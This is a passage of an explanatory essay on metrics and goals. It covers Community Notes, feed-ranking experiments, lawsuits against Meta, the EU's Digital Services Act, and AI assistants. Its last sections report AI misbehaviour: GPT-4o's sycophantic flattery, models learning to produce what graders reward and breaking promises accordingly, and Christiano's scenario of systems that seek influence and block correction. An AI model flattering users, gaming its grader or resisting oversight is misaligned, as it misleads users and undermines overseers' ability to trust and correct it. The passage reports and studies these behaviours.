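*Community Notes* (2025), a study of crowd fact-checking in several languages, reports some evidence that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Coverage is much weaker. Chuai and colleagues analysed 437,396 notes on 233,908 posts, using data up to July 2024. Only 10.0% of the notes appeared in public, and 30.2% of those later disappeared, so about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed up. Only 15% of the posts for which someone wrote a note ever displayed one.

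Notes also appear late because they first need votes from people who disagree with one another. If posts on X lose attention as quickly as those on Facebook, a note that takes a day to pass misses most of the post's audience.

Notes can disappear because the software updates their scores as new ratings come in. In the four hours after a note appeared, ratings rose by 17% for notes that stayed up and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Contributors who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, and those who usually disagreed became more hostile, especially for the notes that disappeared. Notes on health, on politics and on posts by accounts with many followers were more likely to disappear.

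Chuai and colleagues doubt that most vanished notes were bad, because overall ratings became more positive after the notes appeared. When they reran X's formula without ratings from people who usually disagreed with the author, helpfulness scores rose most for the vanished notes. This test is partly circular, because bridging is supposed to count opponents' objections, and removing them tends to raise a score. But the same opponents also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, which is harder to explain as a concern for accuracy. The data can't show whether this was honest disagreement or an organised campaign.

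*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) tested a two-stage model that predicted the following week's ratings with a 5.7% smaller average error than X's formula. But a model that better predicts how contributors will vote isn't necessarily better at finding accurate notes.

### A week with fewer hostile posts

The 2020 Facebook experiments changed the order or the sources of posts and found no effect on affective polarisation, possibly because a feed sorted by date or with fewer like-minded sources can still be full of hostile posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted those posts directly. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

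The researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024, all Democrats or Republicans with some politics in their feeds. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts expressing at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

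Treated participants saw their normal feed for three days, and then the extension changed it for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
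| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on warmth were similar for Democrats and Republicans, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% range for the first experiment runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects on emotions had faded by the final survey. The data also don't show whether the extra warmth lasted, because the researchers asked about it the day after the experiment ended.

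Time spent, reposts and likes didn't change significantly, which is encouraging, but the experiment was too small to rule out losses that a platform would care about. The rate of likes, for example, was 4.15% with fewer hostile posts, against 4.96% in the control group.

### Five rankings, three platforms, six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that tested whether such effects persist. Researchers entered designs for better feeds in a competition, and expert judges evaluated the entries. The organisers chose three and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the five algorithms to Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. The sample included 9,386 Americans, 2,729 of whom kept their normal feeds as a control group.

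The algorithms were as follows:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that classifiers rated as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that broke political stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans.
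- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

Across all five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD compared with the control group, with a 95% range of about 0.004 to 0.05. The index combined people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends in it. The gap in warmth alone narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, but that result just missed significance at the 5% level.

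| Algorithm | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
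| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

(An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.)

Reported experience got slightly worse overall, by 0.038 SD. This index measured whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on the platform, learned something useful, been upset, or seen something bad for the world. *Add News* did best on polarisation and worst on experience, so a platform that judged it by satisfaction would probably have dropped it. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that the added posts may have displaced ones from accounts people chose to follow.

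The experiment found no significant effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other party, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about the other side's support for violence. Even *Add News* didn't improve knowledge. General trust in other people did rise, by 0.06 SD.

The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance, and with that many, one can easily look significant by chance. The p-value for polarisation is about 0.02, and a strict correction would require it to be below 0.005. But all five estimates point in the same direction, as does the result of the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues.

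Stray and colleagues report that daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The increase suggests that X's normal ranking did not already produce as much use as possible. The researchers conclude that some platforms could do better for society without losing business.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, the paper gives nearly the same three figures for its two bridging algorithms alone, while a simple average of all five algorithms gives −0.29 for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and only +0.13 for X, so the headline rise on X may be too large. Second, the changes are small in minutes but not as a share of use. Participants averaged under six minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, so losing 0.37 minutes is a fall of about 7%. By comparison, YouTube faced an early loss of 0.5% when it demoted tabloid-style videos.

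The experiment also lost many participants.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for at least a week (the final sample) | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the last survey, in January 2025 | 3,739 |

People in the treatment and control groups answered the later surveys at about the same rate, so dropout probably didn't cause the difference between the groups. But the survey results come largely from people patient enough to stay, and may not apply to everyone else. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

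The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones. The researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If the extension reached half of a person's use and the effect grew in proportion, changing all of that person's use would reduce polarisation by about 0.05 SD, still a small effect. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because friends would share less hostile posts and creators would have a reason to write more constructive ones.

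### When the bridging score becomes the target

Creators would adapt to what the software measures, which may not be what its designers intended. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward posts for nuance, using a classifier that performed well in its original tests. They removed it from both bridging algorithms because on real feeds it mostly measured comment length. If a platform had kept it, people could have raised their rank by writing more. *Diverse Approval* relied on a language model's predictions of what average Republicans and Democrats would value, and the researchers didn't systematically check those predictions against real people.

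Community Notes uses real ratings, which people can organise to change. Columbia Journalism Review found a Telegram channel that asked its subscribers to vote down a note on one of the channel's own posts. A bridging formula makes such campaigns easier in one respect, because a note needs support from both sides and an attacker only has to remove support from one.

In the earlier example, note B had ratings from 80 people on the left and 20 on the right. If 20 more people on the right rate it "not helpful", the average on that side falls from 0.7 to 0.35. The note's helpfulness then drops from 0.55 to 0.375, which is below the threshold, so the note disappears. Under a simple average it would still score 0.65. Getting a bad note published is harder, but contributors could rate like their opponents for months so that their later votes count as support from the other side. X publishes the code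 and the ratings, so researchers can look for such patterns, but attackers can also study the formula.

Bridging can fail even if everyone votes honestly. It uses agreement between two sides as a proxy for accuracy, and this proxy is least reliable when the sides disagree about the facts. A correct note on a partisan falsehood may never win enough support from the people who believe the falsehood. If both sides believe something false, they may not write a note.

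### Who chooses the goal

Engagement has a political advantage because nobody has to defend it as a vision of a good society. Once a platform ranks for trust or less polarisation, someone has to decide what those words mean. Partnership on AI gives a modest example from local news, in which a panel of journalists found that 85 of 100 top articles in one city's feed came from four outlets. The panel called for more variety but didn't say how many outlets would be enough.

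Critics can fairly describe these experiments as political steering. The researchers set out to change how people feel about political parties, and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* ranked posts lower for expressing moral outrage, which posts exposing real abuses of power often do. Participants in these studies consented, but a platform could make the same change without telling anyone. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

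Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such designs raise "serious ethical and political questions". They reply that conflict is a normal part of democracy, and they want to make it constructive rather than eliminate it or enforce consensus. They also used measures that other researchers had developed. Chenyan Jia, who worked on the X experiment, told Northeastern Global News that the team had been careful about censorship concerns and "didn't remove anything", only moved posts up or down.

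The measurements don't fully support this reply, though it is reasonable as a statement of intent. A smaller gap in warmth doesn't show that conflict has become more constructive, because losing interest in politics would also shrink the gap. Stray and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether affective polarisation leads people to support violence or undemocratic behaviour, and their own experiment reduced affective polarisation without changing support for violence. Affective polarisation is therefore itself an uncertain proxy for the health of a democracy. Moving a post down also has much the same effect as removing it if users don't scroll far enough to see it.

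Leaving the ranking alone isn't neutral either, since X's own algorithm moved some users' opinions in a conservative direction, possibly as a side effect of promoting engaging posts. The public can at least examine and dispute a deliberate goal. But the same tool can serve opposite goals. The one that made some people 2.11 degrees warmer towards their opponents made others 2.48 degrees colder when it was used for the opposite purpose.

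Partnership on AI suggests letting other organisations offer feeds, so that someone who trusts the BBC could use a feed designed by the BBC, and someone else could get health information from a feed designed by a doctor. This would spread the power to choose goals among many groups, but people who never change their settings would still get the platform's default goal.

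## Courts and regulators as a check on metrics

Platforms mostly choose their own goals and metrics, but courts and regulators can hold them responsible for harm those metrics leave out. In the United States, this has happened mainly through lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for such harm and reduce it.

### Two verdicts in March 2026

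Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers for young users sue over design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The New Mexico Department of Justice also sued Meta over the design of its products.

On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer-protection law. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains how the jury arrived at a penalty of $375 million. The judge had asked jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly told them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The jury counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum of $5,000 for each. The penalty therefore depended on the number of these users, not on how badly any of them were hurt.

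A day later, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and that YouTube planned to appeal too. Meta also said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict.

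### What Meta had measured

The New Mexico trial made public several of Meta's internal findings about teenagers.

| Date | Internal finding |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sex, 26% were teenagers |
| May 2020 | Fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time spent |
| August 2022 | 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used it at hours likely to cut into sleep |
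| June 2023 | Teenagers had worse "integrity experiences" than adults, and engagement terms played an especially large part in ranking their feeds |

Meta had therefore measured some of the harm. But these measurements could change a feed only if someone used them to set the value model or decide on a launch, and the 2023 presentation suggests that engagement still counted for more in teenagers' feeds. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for the state, said Meta commonly relied on very short experiments and could instead have measured value over the long run. Facebook's long holdouts show it had the means to do this.

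The judge also found that Meta's public reports on prevalence didn't adequately warn young users. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the reports measure Meta's performance against its own ability to detect problems. A teenager can't learn from them how often people her age come across posts about suicide or eating disorders.

Lawsuits that use internal research as evidence may discourage companies from taking the measurements that would reveal harm, since a company that never asks teenagers about their sleep has no damaging figure to hand over. Penalties for misleading the public may also discourage companies from publishing figures. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in another case, after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta plans to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles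 With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

### The August order and the settlement

After the Santa Fe jury finished, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard a second phase of the case alone. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community. Education Week (2026) reported that Biedscheid, in his ruling on 6 August, likened the platforms to factories, with psychological harm as their pollution. He found that the platforms were a nuisance because their "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where that damages teenagers' health. MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026) reports that he ordered Meta to pay $567 million and limit how long teenagers can use its apps.

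On 18 August, a trial over similar claims by four states began in Oakland, California. It ended eight days later, when Meta settled with nearly every state, though not New Mexico, and the court approved the settlement the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay $12 billion, plus about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

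| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | Settlement | Settlement, if rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month across both apps | 2 hours a day, unless a parent lifts it | 1 hour a day |
| Night | No push notifications, with some exceptions | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block | No access from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| School hours | No push notifications, with some exceptions | No notifications by default | The same |
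| Like counts | Hidden | Hidden by default | The same |

A second Los Angeles trial, over two more teenagers' claims, began with jury selection in late October. Meta settled with both plaintiffs by 30 October, which left Snap as the only defendant. Settlements can bring changes sooner than appeals, but they also mean higher courts don't decide whether the plaintiffs' legal theory is sound. Thousands of similar cases are still pending.

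### Hours as a new target

A time limit is easy to check, but time spent is only a proxy for harm. New Mexico's limit works out to three hours a day. According to Meta's data, the top 1% of the state's teenagers on Facebook use it for at least 290 minutes a day, so the limit would cut their daily use by at least 110 minutes. But someone who uses the apps for two and three-quarter hours, all after midnight, would be within the limit.

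The time teenagers stop spending on Meta's apps may also go to other apps, as it did when people gave up Instagram in the 2020 experiment. Meta could then comply fully without reducing teenagers' total screen time. Meta (2026) similarly says that the limits will be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them. This serves Meta's interests, because it would otherwise lose teenagers' time to its rivals, but the evidence on substitution suggests that it is right.

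A time limit has the same weakness as a ranking based on watch time, since an hour in a support group counts as much as an hour of bait. Within the two hours, Meta can still rank by engagement, and the settlement doesn't restrict infinite scroll. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, and parents can make it the default, according to EPIC, a privacy group. If parents don't, few teenagers may use it, because only 1% or 2% of users adjust such controls. Larry Magid, a safety campaigner who advises Meta, told Fortune that he had tried a chronological feed on Facebook, found it boring and switched back (Sataua (2026), in *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*).

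The settlement also requires Meta to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). If teenagers file 1,000 reports, Meta can meet this target by answering the 900 easiest and leaving the other 100 for weeks. As with other removal deadlines, the six hours start only when someone files a report.

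Hiding like counts may achieve little, judging by Instagram's earlier test. The effect of blocking the apps at night is less certain, but the block addresses lost sleep, a harm Meta had already measured.

For five years, an independent auditor will check whether Meta keeps to the settlement. The auditor can examine raw data and internal documents and report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the reports will apparently be confidential, so parents won't see the data.

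The auditor mainly assesses how Meta carries out the terms. None of the terms that California's attorney general lists sets a goal for teenagers' sleep, mood or schoolwork, so Meta could pass every audit even if those stayed the same. To find out whether the limits help, someone would have to compare teenagers who have them with similar teenagers who don't.

Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* argues that the New Mexico ruling shows the need to judge companies by outcomes for the most affected users. The judge's findings address outcomes, but most of his remedies regulate inputs, such as hours of use, hidden like counts and a weekly warning banner. This is understandable, because a court can enforce a cap immediately, whereas a target for teenage depression would also hold Meta responsible for the effects of families, schools and rival apps.

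### Is the causal evidence strong enough?

Meta's main reply to the verdicts is that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and can't be linked to a single app. Biedscheid accepted that genes, poverty, violence and other platforms also matter, but found that Meta was a significant contributing cause.

He heard from Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, who used a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils to estimate that one in ten of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds had a mental health problem they wouldn't have had without social media. This group made up 21% of all 11- to 17-year-olds with a problem, which implies that about 48% of the age group had one. If mental health follows a bell curve, lowering that share from 48% to 38% would take an average improvement of about 0.26 SD. That is more than four times the effect of leaving Facebook for five extra weeks in the 2020 experiment.

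The two results are compatible, since Ward's covers all social media and years of use by children. But his estimate comes from a survey, adjusted for the other factors it recorded. Depressed teenagers may use social media more because they are depressed, and a survey taken at one time can't fully rule this out. The estimate also doesn't separate Meta's share from that of YouTube or TikTok, both of which American teenagers were more likely to use daily in 2024.

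The jury in a case like Kaley's had to decide what harmed one person, so the verdict is weak evidence about teenagers in general. The average effect on teenagers, whether small or large, also doesn't establish whether she was harmed.

### Design and free speech

Critics of these lawsuits also argue that one can't separate a feed's design from the speech in it. Infinite scroll wouldn't hook anyone if every post were dull, so penalizing a platform for using it may amount to penalizing the posts. A platform that fears liability could hide lawful posts on subjects like self-harm, including those that help people recover. The defendants in Los Angeles repeatedly objected that the plaintiff's questions went beyond design into content.

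The free-speech objection is weaker against a ban on 2 a.m. notifications, which applies whatever they say, than against a ruling on the ranking formula, which would affect which posts people see. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that the Constitution protects a platform's choices when it curates a feed under its own content standards. The court left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to what users do, so a feed ranked purely by predicted engagement might have less protection than one that also scores posts for quality. Time limits such as the notification ban avoid much of this uncertainty, but they don't improve the ranking.

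### Does safety pay?

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the Los Angeles jury that protecting minors is good for profit in the long run. If so, a company that looks far enough ahead would need little outside pressure to do so. YouTube's experience with demoting tabloid-style videos gives this some support.

A teenager who scrolls until 3 a.m. and comes back every night counts as a success under a retention metric. A 2020 Meta presentation linked fewer notifications to less time spent, so muting them has a visible downside for the company, while any long-run gain is uncertain. Lawsuits can change this calculation. The $6 million verdict was trivial for companies the size of Meta and Google, but the prospect of thousands more, and a settlement of up to $17 billion, makes the harm more expensive to ignore.

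### Europe's duty to look for harm

The Digital Services Act covers services of many sizes, but its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must do the following:

- Assess at least once a year whether their design, including their ranking, creates "systemic risks" to matters such as elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.
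- Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user.
- Pay for an independent audit every year.
- Give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The act comes closer than a time limit to regulating outcomes, because it names the harms and leaves companies to find remedies. But each company writes its own risk assessment, decides which metrics to include, and chooses and pays its auditor. Companies can end up aiming for a long report and a favourable audit instead of reducing harm, especially when a risk, such as damage to public debate, has no agreed measure.

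In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations were addictive and broke the law. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found TikTok's time-limit reminders too easy to dismiss and suggested changing the app's basic design. TikTok rejected the findings. The signs the Commission cited are still proxies. If they became official targets, TikTok could improve them by sending fewer but longer videos, without necessarily making children feel better.

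A feed without profiling is only useful if people can keep it. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of such a feed, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that Meta's apps kept returning people to the profiled one. The order protects users' autonomy, and a regulator can easily check compliance. Its social benefit is less clear, because sorting Facebook feeds by date in 2020 had mixed results.

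Giving researchers access to data leaves a company with less of a target to optimise for, because researchers can choose measures that it hasn't prepared for. Access has also caused conflict. In October 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. That December, it issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for obstructing researchers, selling blue ticks that the Commission considered deceptive, and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements.

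Data alone won't settle the causal disputes that came up in New Mexico. Researchers can use a platform's records to see which posts reached teenagers at night, but they usually need a comparison group to learn how the feed affected those teenagers. The act's right to data doesn't include running experiments on the feed, so researchers still depend on the platform's cooperation or on browser extensions, which don't work in the phone apps where teenagers do most of their scrolling.

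## AI assistants and the argument that the gap grows with capability

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write what people read, whereas a feed only ranks what others have written, but their developers still have to combine several scores into one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. It takes a model trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape the finished model, as the weights in a value model shape a feed.

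### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted approval is 0.5 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. The frank answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but if predicted approval is added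 with a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10.

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, and the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because its measures included thumbs ratings, which were also among the training rewards. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups was therefore likely to do well in the trial.

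By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen a problem and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI hasn't said how much each change in the update contributed, so the case doesn't show that thumbs ratings alone caused the problem.

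### Training on approval and continued use

Other evidence suggests that the problem is general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that sycophancy often grows during training on human preferences, the stage meant to make models better behaved. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11 points when the prompt included one of the user's beliefs.

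In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that might lead users to believe something false, adopt the assistant's moral judgments in place of their own, or act against their own values. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of these cases daily.

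The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. In the few conversations where harm seemed to have already happened, ratings were above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice or wording, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and often regretted it. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but ratings may reward harm that goes unnoticed. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers couldn't tell how the same people would have rated a different answer.

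Meta has trained assistants for continued use more directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much those people used them). It trained a reward model mainly on annotators' choices of the more engaging answer. To select training examples, it also used predictions of whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Seven of the eight publicly released versions raised engagement in one-week tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

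Version 12 was the main failure. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored Version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta's team now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign that training has gone too far.

The team could detect this failure because it compared the reward model's scores with actual engagement. A one-week test includes no similar check on engagement itself, such as finding out months later whether people who chatted more were glad they did.

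### Models that learn what the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers. A model can learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce it, even when users or developers want something else. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this tendency, developed at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research.

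Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one style of computer code and users prefer the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If the first copy used the first style 80% of the time and the second used it 30%, the gap in the graders' favour would be 50 points. A model that followed users would have a negative gap.

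The researchers applied the test to versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small.

The later version's honesty also depended more on what it had learned about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. Whether the later version kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents said graders reward honesty or finishing the task.

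To check the method, the researchers tested a different model that others had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 result comes from a single training run without safety training, so it doesn't show that released assistants behave this way. But it gives developers a reason to distrust good results. A model may score well on an honesty test only because it predicts that the grader will reward honesty there.

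### What developers measure now

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user trials looked good, and would give more weight to testers' impressions. Meta's team compares win rates on two sets of prompts and tracks faults such as needless refusals, preachy answers and stock phrases. Anthropic monitors its models during training, and Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled.

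These checks measure how the model behaves, but not what happens to its users over months. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google, argues that developers should take account of long-term effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that found no lasting benefits for users' psychological and social health.

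### Christiano's argument

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within days. *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues that such corrections will eventually fail. It contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaign can learn to persuade Bob by trying many messages and seeing which work, but it can't learn to help him decide well that way, because no quick measure shows whether the help led to the kind of society he wants.

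The argument has four steps:

1. Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. Reducing reported crime is easier to learn this way than preventing crime.
2. Machine learning widens the difference because it can search through far more strategies.
3. As optimisation gets stronger, the proxies come apart from the goals. Police forces that aim for fewer complaints, for example, eventually get them by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.
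4. People can correct the proxies for a while. But the systems become too complex for human reasoning, so the correction itself has to rely on machine learning with measurable targets. Eventually, systems pursuing the existing targets work against any large reform.

Christiano doubts that everyone would agree at any clear moment that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a time. The second part of the essay adds that training may produce systems that seek influence, and that these would score well because good performance is a way to gain it. The grader experiment is relevant here, but it doesn't show that o3 was seeking influence, because its measure doesn't distinguish between possible motives.

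### From metrics to institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to economies, cultures and states. (Douglas and a co-author also worked on the study of Claude conversations.) The paper argues that these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human work. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, which gives workers money to spend on what they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials can refuse orders.

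If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, people lose influence even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Competition puts a firm or a state at a disadvantage if it holds back from using AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to them. GDP could keep rising while a growing share of the economy served purposes unrelated to human needs.

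They also argue that a remedy in one system can weaken another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their standard of living but come to depend on the state for it, while the state no longer relies on their taxes.

### Does stronger optimisation harm the goal?

A growing gap doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. With normal distributions, as described earlier, stricter selection on a metric still improves the goal, but by less than the metric rises. Similarly, an assistant that drafts more answers and sends the one with the highest predicted approval could become more helpful even as the gap grows.

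The third step of Christiano's argument requires performance on the goal itself to get worse, as in strong Goodhart. Meta's version 12 is a small real-world example, since its reward score rose while engagement depth fell. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback loops between a system and its users could make extreme discrepancies more common, which would make this outcome more likely. They illustrate the point only with a simulation.

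The small effects in the feed experiments are evidence against this argument, since platforms had optimised those feeds for engagement for years. One reply is that a feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas an assistant can write a new answer for each person and adjust it during the conversation. This is a reason to expect larger effects, but nobody has yet shown that assistants have them. The two trials cited by Sharma and colleagues found no lasting benefit, which is different from finding serious harm.

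### Can people keep correcting the metrics?

Firms have often corrected bad metrics. YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone, Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But Christiano also expects corrections to work for a while, so these cases can't settle whether the gap grows with capability. They do show that problems are easier to correct when they are visible in single conversations, as sycophancy was, than when the fix would materially reduce a firm's metric, as with the fixes Facebook resisted to protect its interaction metric.

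In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compares the later stage to delegating work to 100 billion employees. By then, he says, the system could stop people from reversing the change, and almost everyone doing the world's work would oppose a reversal.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out protest, political conflict and changes of attitude, which have often redirected technologies. The lawsuits that forced Meta to limit teenagers' use of its platforms are a recent example.

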